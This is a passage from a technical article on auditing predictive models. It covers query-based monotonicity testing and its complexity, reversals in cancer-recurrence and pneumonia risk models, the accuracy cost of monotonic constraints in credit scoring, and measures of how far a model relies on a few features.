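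Chakrabarty and Seshadhri therefore test pairs that differ in one feature by 1, 2, 4, 8 or more levels, up to the full range. With k levels per feature, there are about log₂ k of these step sizes, and for n features their algorithm needs on the order of n log k/ε queries. They later proved that no algorithm for testing monotonicity can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For 20 features with 1,000 levels each and a distance from monotonicity (ε) of 1%, the formula gives about 20,000 queries, before multiplying by the constant.

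The same algorithm can test steepness. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri define a bounded-derivative property with two limits, α and β. If y is the same input as x except that one feature is one level higher, then

α ≤ f(y) − f(x) ≤ β

With α = 0 and no upper limit, this is monotonicity. With α = −c and β = c, it means that the Lipschitz constant is at most c, where distance is the total number of levels changed. A lender can also combine the two by requiring that each extra thousand dollars raise the score by between 0 and 0.02. All three applicants' curves then fail, because A's and C's fall somewhere and B's is too steep. The number of queries doesn't depend on the limits.

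When a feature is continuous, any finite set of queries leaves gaps, and an unrestricted function can take any values inside them. A known limit on the slope makes monotonicity testable. Suppose the curve is never steeper than L and the tester queries it at points h apart. If the outputs never fall from one point to the next, the curve can't fall by more than L·h anywhere between the first and last points, because a larger fall would require a steeper climb before it or a steeper recovery after it. With L = 0.03 per thousand dollars and queries every 1,000 dollars from 20 to 80 thousand, 61 queries whose outputs never fall rule out any fall larger than 0.03 for that applicant. Queries every 10,000 dollars rule out only falls larger than 0.30.

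*Directed Poincaré Inequalities and L^1 Monotonicity Testing of Lipschitz Functions* (Ferreira Pinto, 2023) extends this idea to n features, measuring distance as the average gap between a function and the nearest monotone one. If that gap is ε, the function's downward slopes must add up to at least a constant times ε on average. Since no slope is steeper than L, the function slopes downward along a random feature at a random point with probability at least on the order of ε/(nL), so about nL/ε checks are enough.

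*Directed Isoperimetry and Monotonicity Testing* used a distance based on squared differences and reduced the growth in the number of checks to roughly the square root of the number of features. Its algorithm picks a random point and a random set of features, from one or two to nearly all of them, and checks whether the function slopes downward when they all increase together. It needs about √n·L²/ε² checks.

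Both algorithms need slopes, which a black-box model doesn't provide. The outputs of two nearby queries can be used to estimate a slope if the slope changes slowly enough, which is a stronger requirement than a limit on steepness. Tree ensembles meet neither requirement. Queries can't establish L, the upper limit on steepness, so it has to come from someone who knows how the model was built.

### What full verification costs

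A developer who has a network's weights can try to determine whether it is monotonic over all inputs, as the mixed-integer searches do for trees. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a new proof that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Checking a given violation is quick, but deciding whether one exists is in general as intractable as computing an exact Lipschitz constant.

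Like the proof about glitches, this one starts from 3-SAT. Wurm turns a list of clauses into a network g(z) with outputs between 0 and 1. If no choice of true and false values satisfies every clause, g is zero everywhere. If some choice does, g reaches 1 there. He then adds a feature t, which runs from 0 to 1, and defines

f(z, t) = max(0, g(z) − t)

Wherever g is above zero, f falls as t rises. The network is therefore monotone in t exactly when the clauses can't all be satisfied.

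This is a worst case, and solvers may still handle many networks that people use. Wurm points out that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying that small changes to an input can't flip a network's decision, so existing certification tools can check monotonicity too. For networks with smooth S-shaped units, the problem is at least as hard and probably harder.

### Reversals that are rare but serious

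Wurm's construction also shows that distance from monotone is a poor guide to harm. Suppose there are 30 true-or-false variables and only one choice of values satisfies the clauses. Then f falls as t increases on less than a billionth of all inputs, but on one of them it drops from 1 to 0. Random pairs would almost never reveal this. A property-testing algorithm would correctly accept the network, because changing fewer than one output in a billion makes it monotone.

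Less contrived cases have the same problem. A lender's model might lower the score by 0.3 when income rises, but only for self-employed applicants with a foreign credit history, who make up one in 2,000. With a million applications a year, that affects 500 people. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 39% chance of including any of them. The model's distance from monotone is at most 0.05%, so an algorithm set to detect a distance of 1% may accept it. The fault looks even smaller if distance is measured by the average change in score, because a loss of 0.3 for one applicant in 2,000 averages to 0.00015.

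A lender who suspects such a group can sample it separately. If 300 randomly chosen members show no violation, the violation rate within the group is below 1% with 95% confidence, however small the group is. But the lender has to think of the group first. A directed search might find the reversal even if the lender hasn't thought of the group, but a search that finds nothing doesn't put a bound on the violation rate.

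## When a reversal or a jump is an error

A violation proves that a model isn't monotone, but whether the model is also wrong depends on four further premises:

1. The tester knows which direction is right.
2. Changing the feature on its own makes sense.
3. The reversal is too large and too stable to be noise.
4. The model will meet cases where the association it learned doesn't hold.

If nobody knows which direction is right, a reversal doesn't contradict any expectation. A reversal or jump also affects nobody if the input change that produces it could never happen. One caused by noise is still a defect, but more data or a simpler model may fix it. The premise about future use is the easiest to overlook. Even if the model's curve looks odd, its predictions are correct if whatever caused the reversal will keep operating.

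### Worse cancer, lower predicted risk

In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a patient's bladder cancer would come back. They used data from BOXIT, a trial that enrolled 472 patients at 51 British sites between 2007 and 2012 and examined them on a fixed schedule. They excluded 37 patients who had no recurrence but less than two years of follow-up. Of the remaining 435, 153 (35.2%) had a recurrence.

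The model was a boosted tree ensemble with 18 features. According to published risk guidelines, risk increases with seven of them, including carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive early cancer.

For each patient and each of the seven features, Abbas and colleagues changed the feature to the next-worse value that occurred among the patients, kept everything else fixed, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. A tumour stage of Ta (confined to the bladder's lining), for example, could become T1 (grown into the layer beneath). They did this for 50 training runs, each on a different four fifths of the patients.

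| Feature made worse | Share of changes that lowered predicted risk | Largest single fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Earlier recurrence rate | 7.6% | 10.8 |

Any fall in predicted risk counts as a reversal, however small, and the last column gives only the worst case across all runs, so the table doesn't show how large a typical reversal was. Logistic regression did little better. It gave carcinoma in situ a negative coefficient in all 50 runs, so adding that diagnosis lowered every patient's predicted risk.

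The usual checks did not reveal a problem. One is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had a recurrence above a random patient who didn't (0.5 is guessing). The model's AUC was 0.718. Abbas and colleagues constrained a second version to be monotone in the seven features. Its AUC was 0.723, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Another check is whether the model is calibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, for example, about 30% should have a recurrence. The model predicted about five recurrences for every four that happened. A standard correction fixed this but could not remove the reversals because, like a switch to log-odds, it never changes which of two predictions is higher.

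Abbas and colleagues also looked at SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. Analysts usually plot the average size of each feature's share, and in that plot neither stage nor carcinoma in situ made the top ten. But when Abbas and colleagues kept the signs, the correlation between a patient's stage and its SHAP share was −0.85, which is a clear warning. Counting recurrences by stage would also have revealed the problem. They occurred in 45.1% of Ta patients, 28.4% of T1 patients and 18.8% of Tis (carcinoma in situ) patients.

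### Was the cancer model wrong?

One could object, based on these counts, that the model fitted its data correctly, since patients in BOXIT with worse stages did have fewer recurrences.

The likely cause is that doctors treat patients with more advanced disease more aggressively, which may prevent recurrences. Abbas and colleagues couldn't test this directly, because the trial has no measure of treatment intensity that is independent of severity. They did rule out the 37 exclusions as the cause. Each step up in stage went with a recurrence rate about 40% lower, whether or not they included those patients. A second British trial, PHOTO, had the same pattern.

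If treatment is the cause, the tester may not know the right direction. The guidelines' risk tables came from patients treated before maintenance BCG, a course of immunotherapy given into the bladder. Abbas and colleagues cite later work in which, among patients on this treatment, the number of tumours and earlier recurrences predicted further recurrence, while stage and grade predicted progression and death. So a higher stage may well indicate a more dangerous cancer without indicating a higher risk of recurrence in treated patients.

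Changing one feature alone is also a little doubtful here. Abbas and colleagues list the stages in the order Ta, T1, Tis (carcinoma in situ), and carcinoma in situ is also a separate yes-or-no feature. If the model used that order, raising a patient from T1 to Tis without changing the other feature could create a patient whose stage is carcinoma in situ but who is recorded as not having it.

Noise can't easily explain the reversal for stage, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of recurrence rates ran from 0.45 to 0.76, well below 1. Noise is a serious possibility for the other features. By a standard sample-size formula, a model with 18 features needs 1,454 patients, and 435 are enough for about five. The 50 training runs don't help much, because any two of them share most of their patients.

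This matters most for the number of tumours, which Abbas and colleagues call the decisive feature. In BOXIT, patients with more tumours did have more recurrences, in line with the guidelines. Yet adding tumours lowered the predicted risk in 19.7% of cases, so these reversals can't simply reflect an inverted pattern in the data.

This is good evidence that the model had another problem, most likely overfitting, given so few patients. The reversal may also be real in some subgroup, such as patients whose many tumours led to heavier treatment. Either way, it is only weak evidence about whether the reversal for stage was an error, because the model did match its data for stage.

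Whether a reversal is an error also depends on where the model will be used. Abbas and colleagues argue that an association produced by treatment won't hold in a clinic that assigns treatment differently, which seems right, but they had no data from such a clinic to test it. When they trained on most sites and tested on the rest, the constrained and unconstrained models had the same AUC, 0.721. All of those sites belonged to one trial, so their treatment policies were probably similar. The unconstrained model's low predictions for T1 patients may be correct for a hospital that treats patients as the BOXIT sites did and only wants to schedule check-ups, but they would be dangerous for a hospital deciding whom to treat aggressively.

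The constraints removed every violation, as they must by design, but they also left the three features with the most reversals with almost no influence on the predictions. Out of 18 features, stage fell to 17th place in importance, grade to 15th and carcinoma in situ to last. When the data slope down and the constraint forbids a downward slope, the best permitted fit is usually flat, which is also why a flat line was the closest rising curve to applicant C's. The constrained model therefore relied mainly on earlier recurrences, age, and the number and diameter of tumours, and didn't learn that worse cancer means higher risk.

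Abbas and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, since a model with no stage effect is safer than one with an inverted effect. AUC did not fall, so a cautious hospital has little reason to refuse the constraints. They acknowledge that this is a single trial without external validation, and that neither the reversed effects nor the constraints are causal claims.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The premise about future use is much better supported in an older case. In the mid-1990s, a large American project built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which assigned a lower risk to patients with a history of asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real because asthmatics with pneumonia usually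 went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

Using the model as planned would have broken the link between asthma and low risk. Doctors following its predictions would have sent asthmatics home, where they wouldn't have received the care that made their risk low.

The project's neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma effect too, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it. The team could also have repaired the networks' asthma effect, for instance by retraining them without asthmatics, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

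A query test would have reduced this worry but not removed it. Switching asthma from "no" to "yes" for each patient would have revealed the fault in any black-box model, but only if somebody had thought to list asthma as a feature that should raise risk. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable additive model to data on 14,199 patients and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. In pneumonia records from 78 hospitals, Lengerich and colleagues found that the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease.

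The same prediction can be right for one use and wrong for another. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers but says that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they now receive, and patients with asthma do have a lower risk with that care. A monotonicity test would give the same result in both cases, so it can't show which use is safe.

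Errors like this are also harder to repair than to detect. A constraint would probably flatten the asthma effect to zero. Caruana and colleagues mention that an expert could instead redraw it as a positive effect, but the records contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care, so the expert would have to get the size of the effect from another source. Deleting the feature may not work either, because a model could partly infer who has asthma from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also in the data.

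### Reversals that belong in a model

For many medical measurements, both low and high values are dangerous. In the pneumonia model, the risk was low for body temperatures between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher below 36°C and much higher above 40.5°C. A tester who required risk to rise with temperature would find violations throughout the lower range, but the requirement would be wrong.

Lengerich and colleagues suggest a way to tell such patterns from the effects of treatment. A valley in the risk curve usually marks a healthy range, with danger on both sides. A peak is more suspicious, because it means patients with extreme values do better than those with moderately bad ones. Among pneumonia patients, the curve for creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, has a valley in the risk of death around 1 mg/dL, which is healthy, and a peak around 3.5 mg/dL.

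In recent intensive-care records, the peak lies between 3 and 5, and use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and again at 6. The sickest patients probably do better because they get dialysis.

This is a useful rule of thumb, but Lengerich and colleagues built it into their method, which searches only for peaks, without testing it. It would also miss a treatment effect that produced a steady decline, as stage did in BOXIT.

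Credit models have similar exceptions. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, recommends leaving age unconstrained unless there is evidence that its effect on default runs in one direction, because that effect is often U-shaped.

Other reversals come from the way people record data. Of the pneumonia patients, 91% had a recorded heart rate of 0, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. These patients had a low risk, while patients with real heart rates of 10 to 30 had a high one. A tester who raised the heart rate from 0 to 20 would find a steep jump in risk, but going from "not measured" to "20 beats a minute" isn't an increase in heart rate. Before drawing a response curve, a tester should find out which values are codes rather than measurements.

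### Jumps that are real

A jump in a response curve can also reflect something real, because laws, habits and protocols often change at a particular number. Lengerich and colleagues found that pneumonia patients' risk of death rose abruptly as systolic blood pressure dropped below 80, which they attribute to a treatment threshold. Caruana and colleagues found small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. They suggest retirement as a possible cause of the first, since it can change people's activity, insurance and willingness to seek care. They wonder whether the second occurs because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but note that the estimate is less certain there.

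To check whether the data support a jump, Lengerich and colleagues replace it with a straight line between the neighbouring thresholds and compare how well the two versions predict what happened to the patients:

T = log P(outcomes | curve with the jump) − log P(outcomes | curve with the line)

A large positive T means the jump fits better. Repeating the fit on resampled data shows how uncertain the result is. The method requires outcomes as well as predictions, and it requires a model in which each feature has its own curve. A tester with only query access could roughly approximate the method by comparing the outcomes of real cases just below and just above the jump.

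Even a jump that the data support may disappear in later data. In the oldest of three sets of intensive-care records, the risk of death jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60. In later records from the same hospital, these jumps had smoothed out, but a rise at 80 remained. A model trained on the oldest records would have predicted risk correctly for those patients but not for later ones.

### What monotonic constraints cost

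A developer who decides that a reversal is an error can forbid it during training. The boosting programs LightGBM and XGBoost reject any split that would put the predictions on either side of a threshold in the wrong order, and they limit the values further down the tree so that later splits can't undo the order.

Koklev measured how monotonicity constraints affect performance on five public credit datasets. He chose directions for some of the features, trained models with and without the constraints, and then trained models with all the directions reversed. The table gives his results for XGBoost, with losses relative to the unconstrained model. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

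| Dataset | Cases | Features constrained | AUC loss | Rise in Brier score | AUC loss, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 21.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | 12.7% | about 3.7% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

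On the two largest datasets, constraints in the expected direction barely lowered AUC. The figures for German credit are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The exception is the Polish data, where the constraints covered 41 financial ratios and reversing them lowered AUC only 1.6 times as much as imposing them in the expected direction. This suggests that the data didn't clearly support the expected directions. Many financial ratios also share the same underlying figures, so it may not make sense to change one and hold the others fixed.

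A lender who constrains features on principle would probably lose more predictive performance than this. Koklev chose the directions using the training data as well as economic reasoning, and he left features unconstrained where the evidence was mixed. That tends to exclude the features where a constraint would reduce performance most.

As the last column suggests, a tester can check an assumed direction by imposing each direction in turn and seeing which one reduces accuracy. But this shows only the direction of the association in the data. In BOXIT, it would probably have supported the reversed direction for stage.

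Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, asked five clinicians in which direction each feature affects survival in prostate cancer, then constrained a model to follow those directions for nine features on which most of them agreed. With data on 85,432 patients, the constrained and unconstrained models both predicted ten-year survival with an AUC of 0.77. The unconstrained model's partial dependence reversed for tumour stage and two other measures of severity, including in ranges with plenty of data, so sparse data can't fully explain the reversals.

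Vallon and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on samples of 100 to 8,000 patients. The constraints helped at 100 and 200 patients and made no difference to accuracy above that. The two models' predictions for individual patients grew closer as the samples grew, but the gap levelled off before closing. Accuracy fell when the researchers imposed directions that contradicted the clinicians' judgement. The data therefore supported the clinicians' directions over the opposite ones, but weren't enough to choose between a monotone model and one with reversals, and in that situation it is sensible to choose using expert knowledge.

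Neural networks can be monotone by construction too. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) replaces each weight w with eʷ, which is always positive, and builds the network from rising curves. Each curve's coefficients increase because each one equals the previous one plus another exponential. A rising function of rising functions also rises, so the network is monotone however it is trained. Its accuracy was similar to that of other monotone networks on loan, heart disease and other data.

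They also prove a limit on how many extra internal features a network needs if all of them must be monotone. Suppose a network sorts cases into groups using N internal features, k of which aren't monotone. Then N + k monotone features, at most twice as many, are enough to separate the same groups. The proof uses the fact that a smooth function is the sum of a rising part and a falling part. The result is of limited use to a lender because it covers only internal features, and a later step could combine two rising features into an output that reverses. If the final score has to be monotone, making the network larger won't let it reproduce a reversal.

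### What monotonicity does for applicants

When a model violates monotonicity, an applicant can be rejected for asking to borrow less money, an example given in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (Cole and Williamson, 2019). The paper uses the term "score resentment" for the grievance of a person who would have got a better outcome with objectively worse qualifications. A monotone score rules this out for every possible applicant, including those who resemble nobody in the training data. It also lets a lender safely tell applicants that paying off debt won't lower their score, provided that nothing else in the application changes.

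According to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants because of their sex, race, colour, religion, national origin, marital status or age, because their income comes from public assistance, or because they have in good faith exercised certain consumer rights. These prohibitions do not require a credit score to rise with income.

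One provision does limit how a score can vary with age. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor as long as it doesn't assign a negative factor or value to an elderly applicant's age. "Elderly" means 62 or older, according to the copy of the definitions published by Lexaris, a database of legal texts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adds that a lender can't avoid this condition by using separate scorecards. If one scorecard covers a narrower age range that includes elderly applicants, the system counts as scoring age and has to meet the same condition.

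A tester can check part of this rule with ICE curves for age, looking for scores that are lower from 62 onwards than at younger ages. A dip at 40 that recovers by 50 would break monotonicity but not this rule. The rule applies even if older borrowers in a lender's records defaulted more often, so a model that reproduced that pattern could be accurate and still unlawful.

European Union data-protection law requires firms to give meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. Koklev argues that such duties give firms a strong incentive to use interpretable models, and monotonic constraints are one way to respond. Firms therefore have a practical reason to use these constraints, though the law does not require them.

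### Monotone but unfair or badly calibrated

A monotonicity test compares two applications from the same group, so it can't detect unequal treatment of groups. If a lender's model subtracts 0.10 from every woman's score, each woman's score can still rise steadily with her income, and the model passes.

Removing sex from the inputs doesn't guarantee equal results either. Cole and Williamson simulated college admissions for a majority and a minority group. The two groups had the same average test score, but the majority's scores were more spread out. A higher score meant better later performance in both groups. With a limited number of places, the most accurate rule was to admit everyone above a cut-off. That rule is monotone and ignores group membership, yet the odds of admission were 2.58 times as high for the majority.

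Adding a penalty for unequal admission rates cut the ratio to 1.13 but created a reversal. Applicants who scored between 0.9 and 4.0 had a lower chance of admission than those who scored 0.9. With both the penalty and a monotonicity constraint, the ratio was 1.11 and the reversal disappeared.

Something similar happened with real data on law students, where women tended to have better college grades and lower admission-test scores than men. A network trained with a strong penalty learned to favour lower test scores among students with high grades. Across three real datasets, the monotone networks were usually about as accurate as the alternatives or slightly less so. Equal treatment of groups and monotonicity each needed its own term or constraint in training here.

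Calibration is also separate from monotonicity. Suppose two borrowers have true default risks of 0.10 and 0.40, and a model outputs the squares of those risks, 0.01 and 0.16. Squaring preserves the order of positive numbers, so the model is as monotone as the true risk and has the same AUC as a model that outputs the true risk. But a lender who set interest rates by these outputs would badly undercharge both borrowers.

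A constraint can make calibration worse. In BOXIT, 45.1% of Ta patients and 28.4% of T1 patients had a recurrence, or 37.2% of the two groups combined. If a model used only stage and could not predict a lower risk for T1 than for Ta, the best fit would be 37.2% for everyone. That is too low for Ta patients and too high for T1 patients, as long as doctors treat them as they did in the trial. Other features may make up some of the difference, but a hospital that adopts the constrained model should check its calibration within each stage as well as overall.

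## Measuring reliance on a few features

A model can be monotone, smooth and well calibrated and still rely almost entirely on one input. To measure this reliance, a tester scores each feature's contribution, converts the scores to shares of the total, and summarises how unequal the shares are. The scoring method matters at least as much as the choice of summary, because different methods can give quite different shares for the same model.

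### What is being shared out

In a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the obvious measure of reliance on a feature is its weight. Weights depend on the features' units, so the tester should first multiply each one by its feature's standard deviation. For tree ensembles, the traditional measure is split gain, the total reduction in training error from splits on a feature. Both measures require access to the model's internals.

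Permutation importance needs only queries to the model and known outcomes. The tester shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much the model's error rises. *xplainfi* (2026) traces the method to a 2001 paper by Leo Breiman and recommends several shuffles, since each is random. The result shows how much this model's accuracy depends on the feature, but not whether the feature is necessary. Testing necessity requires refitting the model without the feature and comparing errors, a procedure that *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calls algorithm reliance. If another feature carries the same information as income, a model may rely heavily on income even though a refitted model would do just as well without it.

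SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, works on one prediction at a time. It divides the gap between that prediction and the average prediction among the features. Let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With d features, the SHAP value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

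where the sum runs over all sets that don't contain j. In other words, the tester reveals the features one by one, notes how much the expected output changes when j is revealed, and averages this over every possible order. In a linear model with independent features, φⱼ is simply the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. The usual figure for a whole model is the average of |φⱼ| over many cases. It needs no outcomes, so a feature that moves the output in a useless direction still gets credit.

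The formula doesn't specify how to fill in the unknown features. The tester can either account for their correlations with the known features or ignore them, as in the two rankings of loan applicants' features described earlier. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the first approach conditional and points out that it requires a model of how the features vary together.

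Calculating Shapley values exactly for d features involves 2ᵈ feature sets, so Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP for black-box models, samples them. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used 1,500 sets and 40 background cases for a model with 12 features, or about 60,000 queries per explained prediction.

For neural networks, testers with access to gradients can use methods that need less computation. Gradient*Input multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. Integrated Gradients averages that slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the change in the feature's value. Neither method works on tree ensembles, because their output changes in steps and the slope within each step is zero.

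*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example of how far the methods can disagree. Tree 1 predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Tree 2 is the same but adds 10 for any patient with a cough. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, and the predictions are exactly right.

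For a patient with both symptoms, Tree 1 predicts a risk of 80, which is 60 above its average of 20. If we add fever first, the expected risk rises from 20 to 40, and adding cough then raises it to 80. In the other order, cough adds 20 and fever adds 40, so each symptom gets an average credit of (20 + 40)/2 = 30. In Tree 2, fever still gets 30, but cough gets 35. The table gives cough's share of the total credit over all patients.

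| Measure | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute SHAP value | 50% | 56% |
| Permutation importance | 50% | 56% |
| Split gain | 67% | 44% |
| Number of splits | 67% | 33% |

Tree 2 relies more on cough, yet cough's split gain and split count both go down, because training puts the more informative feature at the top of the tree and the lower splits in these trees get more credit. A concentration figure based on gain can therefore fall when true reliance rises.

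### From shares to a single number

Feature j's share is pⱼ = aⱼ / Σ aₖ, where aⱼ is the absolute value of its attribution. The measures below assume m features sorted from largest share to smallest, and F(k) = p₁ + … + pₖ is the total share of the top k.

Suppose model P has the shares 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and model Q has 0.35, 0.35, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01.

| Measure | Formula | P | Q |
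|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | p₁ | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Top-3 share | F(3) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Herfindahl index | Σ pⱼ² | 0.320 | 0.324 |
| Effective number of features | 1 / Σ pⱼ² | 3.13 | 3.09 |
| Entropy | −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ | 1.36 | 1.18 |
| Gini coefficient | (2 Σₖ F(k) − m − 1) / m | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Evenness E₁ | 2 (m − Σₖ F(k)) / (m − 1) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Evenness E₂ | 1 / (m p₁) | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Higher values indicate more concentration for both top shares, the Herfindahl index, and the Gini coefficient, and less concentration for the other measures. The effective number of features is the number of equally important features that would give the same Herfindahl index.

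The two evenness measures come from *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020), which took them from earlier work. The two measures rank P and Q in opposite orders. E₂ depends only on the largest share, so it always agrees with the top-1 share when m is the same. E₁ is a rescaled Gini coefficient, 1 − G·m/(m − 1), and it penalises Q for barely using two of its features. The Herfindahl index is almost the same for both models.

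A tester worried about one input going missing should probably look at the top-1 share, which is worse for P. The top-3 share, which is worse for Q, is more relevant if the worry is that someone could falsify three inputs. It would take data on real failures to show whether any of these numbers predicts them.

The same conflict occurs in real models. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) computed shares from average absolute SHAP values for boosted trees on eight supply-chain tasks. The top feature's share was 47.3% on one task and 42.6% on another, but the top two features' combined share was 65.9% on the first and 77.0% on the second.

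Three of the measures also depend on how many features the tester counts. If P gains five unused columns, its top-1 share, Herfindahl index and entropy stay the same, but E₁ drops from 0.55 to 0.24, E₂ drops from 0.40 to 0.20, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.36 to 0.68. This is a practical problem for Melis and colleagues, whose malware detectors have over a million yes-or-no features, most of them absent from any given app. They say they used m = 1,000, but for one app they report a top feature with 10.35% of the relevance and an E₂ of 0.22. Those two figures are consistent only if m is 43, presumably the number of features present in that app. With m = 1,000, E₂ would be about 0.01. Evenness scores are comparable only if the testers counted features in the same way.

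Shares also don't measure total attribution. A feature with half the attribution isn't much of a concern if the model's score never moves by more than 0.001.

### Copies and correlated features

Suppose P's top feature is annual income, and the lender adds monthly income as another column. If the model uses both equally, the share of 0.50 splits into two of 0.25. The model still depends on income exactly as much as before, but the top-1 share halves and the effective number of features rises from 3.1 to 5.1. The top-3 share already favoured P over Q, and every other measure in the table now switches from favouring Q to favouring P.

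Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor counts as important. They say SHAP violates this rule.

Adding up the SHAP values of duplicate columns doesn't always give the original feature's value. For the patient with both symptoms in Tree 1, Kumar and colleagues' formulas for conditional SHAP values give each of two identical cough columns 13.3. Their total is 26.7, down from 30 for the single column, while fever's value rises from 30 to 33.3. With two cough columns, at least one comes before fever in a larger share of the possible orders, and fever adds more to the prediction when it comes after cough.

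This can also happen when features aren't copies of each other. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ directly influences the outcome. Once X₃ is known, the other two don't help predict the outcome. Yet splitting the explained variance using Shapley values gives X₁ 11% of the credit, X₂ 28% and X₃ 61%.

Permutation importance has a similar problem because it shuffles one column at a time. If a model uses the average of two identical columns, shuffling one moves the output half as far as shuffling a single column used alone, which adds a quarter as much squared error. The two columns' scores then add up to half of what the single column would have scored. Shuffling can also overstate importance by creating impossible cases. In simulated data from *TRIP* (2025), two correlated features scored much higher under ordinary shuffling than under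 shuffling that preserves the correlation. But *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that correlation-preserving shuffling can substantially understate the importance of highly correlated features. If two columns are near-copies, neither adds much to the other, so both can score close to zero even though the model depends on them.

When several features are correlated, chance can determine which one gets the credit. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that boosting favours whichever feature the first trees use, because later trees are fitted to the remaining errors. They simulated a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. The top feature's share of the group's importance kept growing as they added trees to a single boosted model, but stayed flat when they spread the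 same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the attributions.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) derive a formula for the size of this advantage. If two features have correlation ρ, the favoured one should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other. They also measure this ratio in groups of five features. The last column below shows the share of the group's splits that the favoured feature would get if the other four had equal numbers of splits.

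| Tree depth | Ratio at ρ = 0.9 | Favoured feature's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.30 | 25% |
| 6 | 1.90 | 32% |
| 10 | 2.49 | 38% |
| Formula | 5.26 | 57% |

An even split would give 20%, so the effect is real but much weaker than the formula predicts. At depth 10, the ratio was already 2.23 when the correlation was only 0.3, so correlation explains little of the ratio at that depth.

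The main theorem is that no ranking of correlated features can match every model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair in order. If one training run puts income above debt and an equally good run puts debt above income, any fixed order contradicts one of them. In breast-cancer data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between training runs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two others with a correlation of 0.82 swapped in only 2%, because one was clearly more important. Rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets.

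This matters less for concentration than for rankings. The measures above don't depend on which feature has which importance, so the result stays the same if income and debt swap importance. It changes only when retraining makes the split between them more or less even.

Averaging attributions over independently trained models can make feature rankings more consistent, but it can also understate how much a single model relies on its top features. For the breast-cancer rankings, averaging raised the average correlation between repeated runs from 0.38 to 0.93. Now suppose one run gives the shares 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another gives 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. The averaged shares are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, so the top-1 share is 0.40, although it is 0.60 in each model. The average describes what models of this kind tend to learn from the data, so a tester who wants to know about one deployed model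 has to measure that model.

### Grouping and recoding columns

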